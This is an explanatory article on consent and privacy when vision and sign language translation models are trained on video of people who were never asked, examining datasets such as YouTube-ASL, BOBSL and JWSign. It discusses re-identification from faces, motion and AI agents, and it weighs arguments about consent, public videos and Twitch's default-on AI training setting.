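# Consent and Privacy When Vision Models Are Trained on Recordings of People Who Were Never Asked

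## How recordings of people become training data

Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence that extracts information from images and video, and many of its models analyze people. Face recognition models match a picture of a face to a name or to another picture of the same person. Action recognition models label what someone is doing in a short clip, and lip-reading models turn mouth movements into words. Sign recognition models name the signs in a video, while sign language translation models turn a video of signing into sentences in a spoken language such as English.

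A model has a fixed design and a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In training, developers give the model an example, compare its output with the right answer, adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this thousands or millions of times. Here the examples are recordings of real people. Some of them signed a consent form in a studio, but many more appear in television programmes or web videos and were never asked. The questions of consent and privacy concern the depicted person, meaning anyone visible in a recording, whether or not they uploaded or own it.

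Signing makes these questions harder because the face is part of the language. Mercanoglu Sincan, Pelykh and colleagues (2026) point out in their review, *Machine Translation for Sign Languages*, that in many sign languages raised eyebrows mark a yes/no question, and a shake of the head can negate a sentence that has no negating hand sign. A developer who removes faces from the video therefore also removes some of the grammar. The reviewers also class signing video as biometric data, meaning measurements of the body that can single out a person, because it shows faces, bodies and gaze.

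Ni, Cheng and colleagues (2026) survey 120 datasets in 35 sign languages in *Sign-Language Datasets at Scale*. They define recognition as predicting glosses, which are spoken-language words that stand for individual signs, and translation as producing ordinary text. The same footage can be used for both tasks and later reused for others. *Recognising BSL Fingerspelling in Continuous Signing Sequences* (2026) reuses television recordings of British Sign Language (BSL) interpreters, first released for recognition and translation, for the task of reading words that a signer spells out letter by letter.

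### One clip, from upload to sentence

Suppose a woman explains a recipe in American Sign Language (ASL) while a friend films her, adds English captions and puts the video on YouTube. She is the depicted person and, because she is using a sign language, the signer. Her friend is the uploader, and YouTube is the platform. YouTube stores the video, captions and title, and the friend probably keeps the original file.

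Next, a dataset maker (a group of researchers or a company) selects recordings and publishes them or uses them as training data. *YouTube-ASL* (Uthus, Tanzer and Georg, 2023) describes how researchers did this at Google, which owns YouTube. They retrieved public videos that YouTube's automatic tags had linked to sign language as of January 2022, kept those with captions that someone had uploaded by hand, and filtered by length, picture size and frame rate. That left 88,002 candidates. Three native ASL signers hired by the researchers then checked whether the captions matched the signing, and 11,093 videos passed. The published criteria concern the language, the captions and the technical properties of the videos. Google released the dataset as a list of video IDs. In a links-only release like this, the dataset maker publishes the addresses of videos and leaves the videos where they are.

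The model trainer, who may have no connection with any of the others, downloads the videos on the list and now has a copy of the recipe video. If the uploader deletes the original, later trainers can't download it from that address, but existing copies remain. Uthus and colleagues expected deletions, so they did not set aside a fixed test set from YouTube-ASL.

The trainer cuts the video into clips, one per caption. An average caption lasts 4.8 seconds and has about nine words. Each clip is a series of still frames, which the trainer can reduce to less data in one of two ways. Uthus and colleagues used pose estimates, which are the positions of joints, hands and facial points without the picture itself. Their software, MediaPipe Holistic, estimates 532 points on a person in each frame, and they kept 85 of them: 21 on each hand, six for the shoulders, elbows and hips, and 37 on the eyes, eyebrows,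 lips and outline of the face. With three coordinates per point, each frame becomes 255 numbers. They also dropped every second frame, so an average clip filmed at 30 frames a second becomes 72 rows of 255 numbers. The trainer can store that table and delete the pictures. Uthus and colleagues list privacy and less computation among the benefits of pose input, but note that models using pose estimates have usually done worse than models using video.

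The other way is to run the frames through a second, already trained video network and keep the numbers it computes internally, called features. These have no fixed meaning such as "left elbow", but a trainer can store them in place of the frames too.

Training then links the clip to its caption. Uthus and colleagues fed the rows of pose numbers into T5, a language model already trained on English web text. T5 produced an English sentence, and the training procedure compared it with the caption and adjusted the model's parameters slightly, repeating this across 610,193 captions. The result is one set of parameters for the whole collection, with no separate file for the recipe clip. The model trainer may publish the parameters, sell access to them or keep them private.

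To translate new signing, someone films it, the same software computes pose estimates from the video, and the model returns a sentence. A person who sees only the sentence has black-box access to the model, while someone who has the parameters has white-box access. The translations were still rough, and on a standard test the Google model scored 12.39 on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation's wording matches a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

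Recordings of people using one sign language can also help train a model for another. In *Saudi Sign Language Translation Using T5*, Alhejab, Železný and colleagues (2025) trained a model first on YouTube-ASL and then on their own Saudi recordings, which roughly tripled its score compared with training on the Saudi recordings alone. Americans who signed to a webcam therefore helped, in a small way, to set the parameters of a Saudi translation model.

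*BBC-Oxford British Sign Language Dataset* (Albanie, Varol and colleagues, 2021) describes BOBSL, a collection of BBC programmes from 2007 to 2020 with an interpreter in the bottom right corner of the screen. The interpreters work for Red Bee Media Ltd, which supplies signing to the BBC. The BBC gave the episodes to university researchers, who cropped each one to the square around the interpreter and released the result for non-commercial research. The interpreters' agreement came through their employer, which indicated that it and its staff were happy with research use. Anyone who wants the data must sign a form agreeing to delete some or all of it if instructed. The footage also shows presenters and actors behind the interpreter, and an interpreting company could not consent on their behalf.

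### How face datasets moved from photo shoots to the web

Face recognition researchers began collecting pictures of people without asking them well before sign language researchers did. *About Face* (Raji and Fried, 2021) surveys 133 face datasets from 1976 to 2019, which together hold about 145 million images of 17.7 million people. In the early decades, a researcher who wanted faces had to hire models and photographers. The largest effort of that kind, the FERET database, cost the US Department of Defense and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) $6.5 million. Its makers photographed 1,199 people in 15 sessions between 1993 and 1996. Papers from this time often record the participants' informed consent, and some datasets were shared only on physical hard drives. Some government collections were an exception even then, because they used mugshots and visa photographs.

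Labeled Faces in the Wild, a test set released in 2007, was the first to take unconstrained faces from the web, according to Raji and Fried. Its 13,233 images of 5,749 people trace back to a collection of captioned Yahoo! News photographs, according to Adam Harvey Studio's *Origins and Endpoints*. Other researchers then collected faces from Google image searches, Flickr and YouTube, and a few set up cameras in a café or on a campus. In 2014 Facebook trained its DeepFace model on four million profile images and came close to human accuracy, which persuaded the field that it needed far more data. The average face dataset grew from 11,250 images in the decade after FERET to 2.6 million after 2014.

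According to Biometric Update's *Datasets behind face biometrics reveal fields’ ethical backslide*, a trade-press report on the survey, the share of datasets whose subjects had consented fell from over 86 percent in the FERET period to 8.7 percent after 2014. Raji and Fried attribute the decline largely to the scale of web collection, which gave researchers more varied faces at much lower cost but made it unmanageable to get each subject's agreement. The survey stops at 2019 and covers only still photographs, so its percentages don't directly measure consent in datasets of video or signing.

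### Where the signing comes from

Uthus and colleagues similarly sort sign language datasets by whether researchers record new footage, take interpreted television from a broadcaster, or gather video from online platforms. Recording new footage is slow. For *How2Sign*, Duarte, Palaskar and colleagues (2020) brought 11 signers into a studio, with consent forms, to translate instructional videos into ASL. Each hour of finished video took about three hours to prepare, record and review, and linguists then needed about an hour to write glosses for every 90 seconds.

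Web collection goes much faster. In *YouTube-SL-25*, Tanzer and Zhang (2025) built a multilingual successor to YouTube-ASL without the hired native signers used for the original. One of the two, a hearing non-native signer, sampled videos channel by channel over a four-day weekend and accepted or rejected most channels as a whole. In *Think in Latent Thoughts*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took YouTube videos of Hong Kong government and Legislative Council briefings with an interpreter in view, cut them into 432,000 clips, and transcribed the speech with OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper. Their dataset, LC-HKSLT, therefore uses the speakers' voices as well as the interpreters' signing. In *JWSign*, Gueuwou, Siake and colleagues (2023) used the Jehovah's Witnesses' website as their source.

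| Dataset | Hours | Signers | Where the video came from | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How2Sign | 79 | 11 | New studio recordings | Duarte and colleagues |
| BOBSL | 1,467 | 39 | BBC programmes with interpreters | Albanie and colleagues |
| YouTube-ASL | 984 | over 2,500 | YouTube | Uthus and colleagues |
| JWSign | 2,530 | about 1,500 | Jehovah's Witnesses website | Gueuwou and colleagues |
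| YouTube-SL-25 | 3,207 | over 3,000 | YouTube (includes YouTube-ASL) | Tanzer and Zhang |
| LC-HKSLT | 1,311 | 14 | YouTube videos of Hong Kong public briefings | Jiang and colleagues |

Of the signer figures, only How2Sign's is a count of people the researchers had met. For the two YouTube collections, the dataset makers counted channels and treated the total as a lower bound, because one channel can feature many signers. This method can greatly undercount signers. It would give three for OpenASL, an earlier ASL collection whose makers counted about 220. Counts differ even for BOBSL, which shows a few dozen professional interpreters. The 2026 fingerspelling paper gives 37 signers, while Albanie and colleagues give 39. Dataset makers who can only estimate how many people appear in a collection don't have a list of the people they would need to ask for consent.

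The table also understates the amount of video used in training, because it covers only collections that their makers have described for release. The models in *Scaling Sign Language Translation* (2024) were trained on about 6,600 hours of captioned YouTube signing, around twice the largest figure above.

### JWSign and its argument

Gueuwou and colleagues built JWSign to widen a field that had concentrated on the sign languages of rich countries. They explained in more detail than most people who collect video from the web why they thought consent was unnecessary. Jehovah's Witnesses publish signed Bible translations, verse by verse, and record them in studios in each country with translators who are deaf or grew up in deaf communities. From these videos the researchers assembled 2,530 hours in 98 sign languages, distributed very unevenly, from 211 hours of Brazilian Sign Language to two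 clips of Cameroon's. The estimate of about 1,500 signers comes from clustering their faces with software.

The release provides links instead of the videos themselves. An index file lists the video address, start and end times, and text address for each verse, and a small program, the loader, uses the index to download the material to the user's computer. The site's terms do not allow others to host the videos. Gueuwou and colleagues wrote to the organisation's legal offices in New York and in Thun, Switzerland, to request permission, but did not write to the signers. They had received no reply from the offices when they published.

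For their own translation models, they used features instead of pose estimates. They shrank each frame to 224 by 224 pixels and passed the frames through I3D, a video network designed for action recognition. Other researchers had already fine-tuned this copy of I3D (trained it further) on BSL from BBC broadcasts, so footage of British interpreters helped set the parameters that turn a Ghanaian signer's clip into numbers. I3D processes 64 frames at a time, moves forward by eight, and produces 1,024 numbers for each position. An average JWSign clip lasts 19.3 seconds, or about 578 frames, which is some 87 million numbers as pixels. I3D reduces the clip to 65 rows of 1,024 features, or 66,560 numbers, and the translation model receives only these and the text of the verse.

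The translations were poor. The best language pair, Japanese Sign Language into Japanese, reached a BLEU score of 7.08, and the researchers described the models as far from usable. They published the training code and the loader but did not release the trained models.

In the ethics statement, the part of a paper where authors describe risks, consent and safeguards in their own words, Gueuwou and colleagues say that they did not contact the roughly 1,500 people for consent and that they believe the research poses no risk to those people's privacy. Their reasons, with each step on its own line, are these:

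1. The dataset makers distribute no videos, only links.
2. The models they train do one thing, which is to turn signing into text.
3. They do not share the trained models.
4. Therefore nobody can recover personal information, such as a face, from a trained model.
5. Therefore the research poses no risk to the privacy of the people in the videos.

The statement draws step 4 from the first two premises. Step 3 appears only in brackets, as a further safeguard, because outsiders would have no access to the model even if it did hold something personal. The argument also relies on an unstated step, that research without privacy risk does not need the depicted person's consent. Without that step, the five lines would show that the signers were safe but leave open whether anyone should have asked them. The following sections test these steps against measured results and the law, beginning with what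 it takes for a recording to identify someone.

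## When a recording identifies someone

The JWSign argument depends on what counts as personal information, so this section starts with when a recording identifies a person. A recording is identified if it comes with a link to a particular person, such as a name in the title. It is identifiable if somebody could make that link, either from the recording alone or by combining it with other information they can get. It is anonymous if nobody could make the link with the means they are reasonably likely to have. European and Californian privacy laws, which a later section covers, use a similar idea. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) summarise both in *MultiPriv* as protecting data that someone can reasonably link to an individual.

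The recipe video would identify the woman if the friend put her name in the title. Even without the name, a neighbour would recognise her, and a stranger could look through the friend's channel for clues. She might be anonymous to a student abroad who downloads the clip for an experiment. Whether a video identifies someone therefore depends partly on who watches it, and a dataset maker who publishes a clip can't choose its viewers.

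### Cues besides the face

A video can identify someone by more than their face. Clothing, gait and carried objects all help software match a person across different cameras. According to *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), some of that software works from body pose even after the person has changed clothes. Voice is another cue when a dataset maker uses the soundtrack, as with the Hong Kong briefings in LC-HKSLT. The background may show a street, a school badge or a kitchen that a friend has visited. The platform adds a channel name, a date and a web address that links to the original video.

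These cues identify people more easily in a small community. *Person Identification from Pose Estimates in Sign Language* (Battisti, van den Bold and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of 5,500 people who grew up with Swiss German Sign Language or learned it early, plus about 13,000 hearing people who use it through work, family or interest. A viewer might be able to tell only that a signer is a woman, which of seven age bands she belongs to, and which of five regions she comes from. If these traits are independent and split the community evenly, about 80 of the 5,500 people would match. In a population of 5.5 million speakers, about 80,000 would. One more detail, such as an employer, may be enough to pick out one of the 80, and many members of the community will know some of them personally.

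### How software groups clips by face

Face recognition software turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers called a face embedding. To train the neural network that computes the embedding, developers use pictures labelled by person and adjust the network when it places two pictures of one person too far apart or pictures of two different people too close together. The software then compares faces by measuring the distance between their embeddings.

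*Unmasking Face Embeddings* (Rubab, Tong and Ross, 2026) reports how well the face recognition model ArcFace separates people in a set of celebrity photographs. ArcFace produces 512 numbers per face, and the similarity between two faces is scored from −1 to 1. Two pictures of the same person scored 0.49 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.17. Pictures of two different people averaged 0.08, with a standard deviation of 0.12. The two ranges overlap, so any cut-off makes some mistakes. If the scores follow bell curves, a cut-off of 0.3 would miss about 13 percent of same-person pairs and wrongly match about 3 percent of different-person pairs.

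Gueuwou and colleagues counted the signers in JWSign using face embeddings. An open-source face recognition toolbox turned the signer's face in each clip into a list of 128 numbers, and they grouped the lists with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that doesn't require the number of groups in advance. DBSCAN takes one point and, if at least a chosen number of others lie within a chosen radius (here 0.2), starts a cluster with them. It repeats the check from each new member until the cluster stops growing, then moves to an unused point. Points with too few neighbours and no cluster within reach count as noise.

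The researchers clustered signers separately for each sign language. They assumed that nobody appears in two languages, because the studios record in each country. The clusters added up to 1,460 signers, which they rounded to 1,500. In a footnote they report that the method worked less well for Black and Asian signers and that they expect the true number to be higher. That implies the software merged different people into one cluster. African and Asian sign languages make up 40 of the 98 in the dataset, so the errors probably fall mostly on the languages that earlier research had neglected. A merged cluster does not protect the people in it, because anyone who relied on it would attribute one signer's clips to another.

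So the dataset makers had a tool on their own computers that could tell most of the signers apart, while their ethics statement described the privacy risk as nil. The clusters have numbers rather than names, so to name someone, a searcher normally also needs a gallery, which is a set of face pictures with names attached. A searcher with even one named wedding photograph of a signer can compute its embedding, find the nearest cluster and retrieve that person's clips. The signers in JWSign are therefore identifiable, even though the dataset lists no names.

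Some companies maintain much larger galleries. Clearview, which sells face search to police forces, was testing a tool in September 2026 that uses a face match to find a person's possible addresses, employers, aliases, associates and social media accounts, as Lacsina reports in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life*.

A searcher may not need a gallery to identify a famous person, because image models trained on captioned web pictures learn to associate names with well-known faces. Rubab and colleagues used 350 celebrities to fit a simple conversion from face embeddings to the representations these models use, and could then match other celebrities' face embeddings to written names. A Bible translator in Ghana is probably not famous enough for this to work.

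Another of their results applies to anyone. They searched a collection of converted embeddings with phrases such as "a person wearing eyeglasses", and their best conversion was almost as accurate as the image model's own embeddings (0.542 against 0.555 on a scale from 0 to 1). A company that deletes the photographs but keeps the embeddings therefore still holds a rough description of each person's appearance.

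### Recognising people by movement alone

A dataset that removes signers' faces and keeps only their movement may still identify them, because signers have personal habits of movement much as speakers have recognisable voices. In *Person Identification Based on Sign Language Motion* (Bigand, Prigent and Braffort, 2020), deaf viewers saw four signers of French Sign Language as moving points of light, without faces or clothes, and recognised those they knew more often than they would have by chance.

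In *Machine Learning of Motion Statistics Reveals the Kinematic Signature of the Identity*, Bigand and colleagues (2021) then gave a similar task to a computer. Six deaf native signers described pictures while ten cameras tracked markers on their upper bodies 250 times a second. The researchers took five seconds from each of 24 descriptions per signer and reduced the body to 19 points on the head, trunk, arms and hands. The data contained no facial expressions and very little about hand shape.

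For each sample, the researchers calculated statistics such as the average position of each point, how much its speed varied, and which points tended to move together. A classifier learned from 23 samples per signer and then identified the signer in the remaining one, and the researchers repeated this until they had tested every sample. The classifier was right 95.1 percent of the time, against 16.7 percent for guessing. Making all the signers the same size left the score unchanged. Giving them the same proportions, such as arm length, lowered it to 93.8 percent, and giving them the same average posture lowered it to 86.8 percent.

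The last figure is slightly inflated because the researchers condensed the statistics into components and kept the number of components, 69, that scored highest on this same test. With the first 24 components, the score was 79.2 percent. The classifier also had only six candidates and very precise measurements. Finding one signer among thousands in web video would be much harder. The section on hiding identity covers machine identification from ordinary pose estimates and attempts to prevent it.

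Battisti and colleagues tested whether people could recognize signers under conditions closer to those of a real dataset. They took 45 clips of nine people using Swiss German Sign Language, each 7 to 12 seconds long, and converted them into moving skeletons with MediaPipe Holistic, the software Google's researchers used for YouTube-ASL. They asked 21 raters to name the signers. The deaf experts were native signers or had learned to sign early, the interpreters were hearing professionals, and the learners were hearing beginners. The table counts only signers whom the rater knew.

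| Raters | Number of raters | Correct names, all signers | Correct names, one television interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaf experts | 4 | 33.1% | 55.0% |
| Interpreters | 4 | 14.1% | 73.7% |
| Learners | 13 | 7.7% | 3.1% |

Six of the raters also appeared in the clips, and the two deaf experts among them recognised themselves in eight of ten answers. Excluding those ten answers lowers the deaf experts' rate from 33 to about 30 percent. The learners' low rate matters less than it seems, because they were beginners who barely understood the language.

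Raters explained their correct answers by posture, head movements, fluency and signing style. The signer deaf experts recognised most often was a learner, and the experts who knew this person named them in eight clips out of ten. One rater identified the learner by "the way this person signs the word NAME" and by exaggerated mouth movements. The percentages are rough because there were only four deaf experts and four interpreters. Raters also had to know at least some of the signers to take part, so the results show how well acquaintances can identify signers, and a stranger could not have named anybody. In a community this small, though, many people who watch a signing video will know the signer.

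Battisti and colleagues also report a classifier that picked the right signer about one time in three. Its F1 score, which combines missed and mistaken identifications into a number from 0 to 1, was 0.31. The classifier's inputs were the raters' scores for how fluent and how comprehensible each clip was, plus the number of signs in it. It never received the skeletons, so the result is weak evidence of whether software could recognise people from them.

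### What signing discloses besides a name

A video can reveal sensitive things about a person before anyone knows who the person is. Someone who signs fluently at home is probably deaf or close to someone who is. Interpreters sign fluently too, but viewers can often tell the difference. Battisti and colleagues asked raters whether each skeleton belonged to a deaf signer, an advanced hearing signer or a beginner. Raters overall were right 66 percent of the time and deaf experts 85 percent, compared with about 33 percent for guessing. Deaf signers were the hardest group to classify, but raters overall still identified them correctly 55 percent of the time and deaf experts 73 percent. A dataset maker who replaces the video with skeletons therefore still publishes imperfect evidence of who is deaf.

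Movement also reveals other traits. Bigand and colleagues (2021) cite experiments in which viewers worked out a person's gender or emotional state from moving points of light, and a study of elderly French signers which suggests that signing speed may indicate age.

In JWSign, a clip also links the signer to a religion. Gueuwou and colleagues describe how the translators attend congregation meetings and hold Bible studies with deaf people outside the organisation. A viewer could reasonably conclude that someone translating the Bible for the Jehovah's Witnesses is a member. Some of the language communities are small. The Swiss German Sign Language part has 270 clips, about an hour and a quarter in total, and people in a community of 5,500 could easily know whoever appears in them.

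The link could be dangerous in some countries. JWSign contains about 110 hours of Russian Sign Language, and Russia's Supreme Court banned the Jehovah's Witnesses as an extremist organisation in 2017. The organisation had already published these videos, but the dataset's index and loader would make a systematic face search easier.

### What general-purpose AI models can work out

A few years ago, identifying someone from scattered clues took specialised software or a lot of patience. General-purpose AI models that accept images, such as OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini, now do part of this work. The evidence that they can work out locations and link clues is stronger than the evidence that they can identify people by their faces.

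Some models recognize very few faces. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) tested InternVL3.5-14B, which anyone can download, on four pictures each of several celebrities. The model named Barack Obama and Donald Trump every time, Cristiano Ronaldo once, and Lionel Messi never. If a model can't name Messi, it won't name a private signer from the face alone.

Sun and colleagues tested whether a model can work out that separate pictures and documents concern the same person. They invented 40 people, gave each one ten images and a written profile, and asked models to connect them. GPT-5 scored 0.46 out of 1, mainly because it refused 45 percent of the questions, and it was right on 91 percent of those it answered. Qwen3-VL, a model with downloadable weights, scored 0.87 and refused about 1 percent. A low score can therefore reflect the developer's policy on refusals more than the model's ability, and a person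 who wants to identify someone can choose a model that rarely refuses.

Models are better at identifying places. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Not Where You Think*, collected 525 ordinary outdoor photographs from around the world, excluding famous landmarks and anything that directly gave the location. Gemini-3-Flash placed 25.7 percent of them within one kilometre and 58.5 percent within 25 kilometres, for about 17 cents per picture. Broad features such as climate and vegetation helped it find the region, while small distinctive details mostly helped it find the street.

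General models have overtaken specialised ones on two standard tests of identifying where a photograph was taken. *Where or Who?* (2026) found that the reference pictures often included other photographs by the same photographer, so a program could score well by recognising the photographer. With these removed, Gemini-3.8-Flash and GPT-6.1-Sol ranked first and second on both tests. Indoor footage may be harder to locate, but many web videos include at least a few seconds of a street or a view from a window.

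Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Pervasive Blind Spot*, collected 508 everyday video clips from 58 people in China and asked models to infer where each person lived, among other things. Models that received the whole video were right in 16 to 45 percent of the answers they gave, compared with 31 percent for human judges. The researchers call the models' ability superhuman, but the model that scored 45 percent declined to answer for 70 percent of the videos, so it was right on only about 13 percent of all the videos. The humans, who declined a third of the time, were right on about 21 percent, and one of the less cautious models on about 28 percent. Newer models would probably do better.

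The larger change may be that AI agents, which can search the web and take many steps by themselves, now combine weak clues with little effort. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, tested agents on a well-known release of film ratings from which Netflix had removed the customers' names. When given the fewest clues, the agents re-identified 79.2 percent of people, compared with 56.0 percent for an older matching method. Film ratings are very different from video, and none of these studies asked a model to name a private person in a signing clip. But such a clip often comes with a caption, a channel name and a visible background, the kind of clues that agents can look up.

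### A blurred interpreter and an unnamed skeleton

A well-known television interpreter can still be identified after a dataset maker blurs their face. The blur defeats a face embedding, but the interpreter's hair, build, clothes and way of signing remain visible. The programme and its date narrow the search to whoever was on duty, and in BOBSL all the interpreters work for one company. A colleague would need only the clip, since the interpreters in Battisti and colleagues' study named a colleague from television in nearly three out of four clips from a pose skeleton alone, which contains less information than a blurred video. Anyone who finds the original broadcast can see the face.

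Whether a skeleton identifies a private person in a community of about 5,500 native signers depends more on the details. If the file keeps the address of the source video, as a links-only dataset must, anyone can open the original and see the signer's face for as long as the video stays online. If the dataset maker deletes the address, a stranger probably can't name the signer. Judging by the Swiss results, a deaf acquaintance might recognize the signer from about three clips in ten, and a dataset usually holds more than one ten-second clip of each person. The captions also remain, and a story about working at a particular school may identify the signer to someone who knows the school. The skeleton is much harder to identify than the video, but acquaintances, whose opinion of the signer matters most, can still identify it.

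## Consent, and whether a public video supplies it

Software and acquaintances can identify many of the people in these datasets, so dataset makers need a reason for using the recordings without asking them. Some believe they already have permission, because the video is public or the video's owner has agreed. Others, including Gueuwou and colleagues, think they don't need permission. Both positions depend on what consent is.

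### The four parts of consent

Informed consent is a free, specific and revocable agreement that the depicted person gives after learning about the use. The modern rule grew out of medicine. In 1947, the judges who tried Nazi doctors at Nuremberg put voluntary consent first among their conditions for experiments on people.

Suppose a university wants to train a translation model on the recipe video from the first section. To consent, the woman in it first needs to know who will hold the video, what they will do with it, who else will receive it and what could go wrong. Researchers usually explain this in a written form several pages long. Bragg, Caselli and colleagues (2021), in *The FATE Landscape of Sign Language AI Datasets*, warn that such a form is probably not enough for deaf signers, many of whom prefer not to use written language. The team, four deaf and five hearing researchers,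 suggests also explaining the terms in sign language.

Her agreement must also be freely given, which means she can refuse without losing something she depends on, such as a job or her standing in a congregation. She must be old enough to understand the choice.

Consent to a specific use covers only that use. Someone who agrees to help a university caption cookery videos has not agreed to help train a face recognition model for the police. Bragg and colleagues use "mission creep" to describe how people find new uses for a dataset once it exists. Dataset makers could ask contributors for fresh consent, but by then many are hard to contact.

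She can withdraw her consent later, and the university then stops using the video. Withdrawal has less effect if other people have already downloaded copies, a problem discussed in the section on ethics statements.

### What dataset makers offer instead

The simplest substitute for consent is the upload itself, but uploading a video shows only that the uploader was willing to let people watch it. In the recipe example, the uploader is the friend. *From Human to Data to Dataset* (Scheuerman, Weathington and colleagues, 2023), a study of 125 computer vision datasets made from public sources, illustrates the problem with an imaginary events photographer who posts pictures of weddings and birthday parties on Flickr. Researchers copy the pictures into datasets for face detection, gender classification and ratings of facial beauty, and neither the photographer nor the guests find out. The website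 exposing.ai lets people search six datasets built from Flickr, but it matches usernames, so the photographer could find the pictures there and the guests could not.

Platform terms are a contract between the platform and the account holder. The friend accepted YouTube's terms when she opened her account, but the woman on camera may not have an account. The terms don't help an outside researcher much either, because YouTube prohibits scraping and unauthorised downloads. YouTube's *Your content & third-party training* describes a separate setting that lets outside companies train AI models on a channel's videos. It is off by default, and only channel owners and other rights holders can turn it on, so the people they film have no say. The setting doesn't cover Google's own use of the videos, and Google researchers made YouTube-ASL.

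A copyright licence gives permission to copy a recording, and the right to grant one usually belongs to whoever made the recording. The friend could release the recipe video under a Creative Commons licence, which lets strangers reuse it, but the standard licences do not cover privacy or publicity rights. A researcher who follows the licence has the friend's permission to copy the video but no agreement from the woman.

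An employer's or broadcaster's permission can come closer to consent, because an employer knows who its staff are and can ask them. Red Bee, for example, vouched for its interpreters in BOBSL. But the researchers can't tell whether each interpreter felt free to refuse, and an interpreter who later objects has no agreement of their own to revoke.

### Twitch and the people who did not opt out

Companies also treat silence as agreement. On 12 August 2026, Amazon's livestreaming platform, Twitch, introduced a setting that lets Amazon train generative AI (models that produce text, audio, images or video) on a channel's streams, recordings, clips and chat. Twitch turned the setting on for every user and put it at the bottom of the security settings page, as 404 Media reported in *Twitch is Mining Peoples' Streams to Train Amazon's AI*. The setting has led to a lawsuit, which Courthouse News was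 the first to report, according to Engadget's *Twitch and Amazon hit with lawsuit for training AI with streamers' content*.

Eight days later Warren Pandiscia, a streamer from Connecticut, sued both companies. According to The Next Web's *Twitch and Amazon face a class action over livestream AI training* (2026), he alleges that Twitch did not notify streamers by email or pop-up, and that its earlier privacy notice did not disclose AI training. He also quotes Twitch's chief product officer, Mike Minton, who defended the default by saying that if streamers had to opt in, "nobody would opt in." Minton said he did not know whether Amazon had already trained models on users' streams. The complaint names one Amazon model, the video generator Nova Reel, but does not allege that Amazon trained it on any Twitch streams. Neither company had filed a response when the article was published.

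The complaint also says that Twitch rewrote the licence in its terms of service on the same day, so that it now covers the business of Twitch's "affiliates". LiveReacting's *Twitch AI Training Setting Is On by Default* (2026), a guide from a company that sells streaming software, compares the old and new documents and disputes part of the press coverage. It notes that the terms still don't mention AI and that the new wording on generative AI is in the privacy notice. On either account, a streamer who read both documents in July would have found nothing about AI training.

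The opt-out offers some of what consent requires, because a streamer who finds the setting can refuse and keep the account. But many streamers may never find it, and it applies only to future training. The purpose is also broad. Twitch gives the example of using a streamer's voice to improve captions across Amazon. If most people leave settings alone, a streamer's failure to opt out is no evidence of agreement, though some of those streamers may not mind.

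The setting offers no choice to people who appear on someone else's channel, because it belongs to the account. Twitch's help page explains that when a user chats on another person's stream, the streamer's preference decides whether the chat is available for training. A guest, a sign language interpreter or a child who walks past the camera is in the same position. Pandiscia's complaint, as quoted by Insider Gaming, claims that the companies' systems are "incapable of obtaining" the consent of everyone they record. But he proposes to represent a group of content creators, so a guest without a channel would not be included.

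### "It was already public"

The most common argument for not asking goes like this:

1. The video is public.
2. Whoever makes something public accepts any lawful use of it.
3. Training a model is a lawful use.
4. Therefore the person in the video has accepted training.

Four examples show where consent can be inferred from a public video and where it can't: an interpreter who signs for a parliament, like those in LC-HKSLT, the Hong Kong collection; a volunteer who signs scripture for a religious organisation; a vlogger who films and uploads her own signing; and a child in a video that a relative has posted.

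Of the four, only the vlogger made her own video public. The parliament published the interpreter's video, the organisation published the volunteer's, and the relative published the child's. A defender can change the argument's second premise to "whoever knowingly appears in a public video". This includes the interpreter and the volunteer, who knew that people would watch, but not the child, who may not have understood what publication meant. Whether training is lawful depends on the country and on legal grounds other than consent, which the section on law covers.

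It is doubtful that even the vlogger accepts every lawful use of her video. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum gave the best-known reason in 2004 with her theory of contextual integrity. She argues that each setting in which people share information, such as a clinic, a school or a friendship, has norms about where the information may go. Five things define a flow of information: whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. A patient tells a doctor about an illness in confidence. If the doctor sells the record to the patient's employer, the information is the same but the recipient and the terms have changed, and the doctor has broken the norms of the clinic.

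On this view, public places have norms too. The scripture volunteer's organisation shows her face and signing to deaf viewers who want to understand the Bible. Anyone could already watch the video, but when Gueuwou and colleagues built JWSign, it also reached machine learning researchers with a quite different purpose, and the terms became downloading in bulk and grouping signers by face. Nissenbaum treats a break with existing norms as a reason to object, but a defender can overcome the objection by showing that the new practice better serves the values and purposes of the setting.

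Bragg, Koller and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Collection of Sign Language Datasets*, tested whether signers care who receives their recordings. They recruited 61 ASL users online, 34 of them deaf or hard of hearing. Each signed HELLO to a webcam that wasn't recording, then imagined it had been and said who could use the clip to make apps respond to ASL. If the clip stayed within the organisation, 90 percent would have allowed a Deaf advocacy group inside a company to use it, and 89 percent a Deaf Studies group at a university. Only 36 percent would have allowed the clip on a public website.

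The clip and the purpose were identical in all three cases, so the fall from about 90 percent to 36 percent fits Nissenbaum's theory well. The survey was small and hypothetical, and the private recipients sounded friendly. The respondents included 25 hearing people, who worried more than the others about embarrassing themselves. The researchers did not ask about videos already online, whose owners have accepted some exposure.

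The defender can reasonably reply to Nissenbaum that norms change. Most people who post video have probably heard by now that companies train AI on material from the web, so training may be part of what posting involves. The vlogger may also want to reach people who can't sign, and a translation model would help her do so. Hearing students learn ASL from her videos without asking permission, and a model, like the students, extracts general patterns from the videos.

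Part of this reply is right. Scheuerman and colleagues report that the public was largely unaware of research uses of its data, but they wrote in 2023 and awareness has probably grown since. Still, people can know about a practice without accepting it, as the Twitch suit shows. Most datasets in this field also predate the change. The recordings in BOBSL and YouTube-ASL, for example, are all older than ChatGPT, so the people in them could hardly have accepted a norm that did not yet exist. The comparison with students fits training better than it fits the dataset, because a student doesn't keep thousands of signers' videos or hand out a list of them.

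The argument that a public video supplies consent is therefore fairly strong for a vlogger who posts today and knows about AI training. It is weaker for the interpreter and the volunteer, whose videos someone else published for a particular purpose, and it does not establish consent for the child.

### "Nobody is harmed"

JWSign instead argues that the people in the videos don't need to give permission because training doesn't harm them. The next two sections examine whether a trained model can disclose its training data. Even if it can't, the dataset may expose people, because JWSign's index makes it easier to search for signers whose religious organisation Russia has banned.

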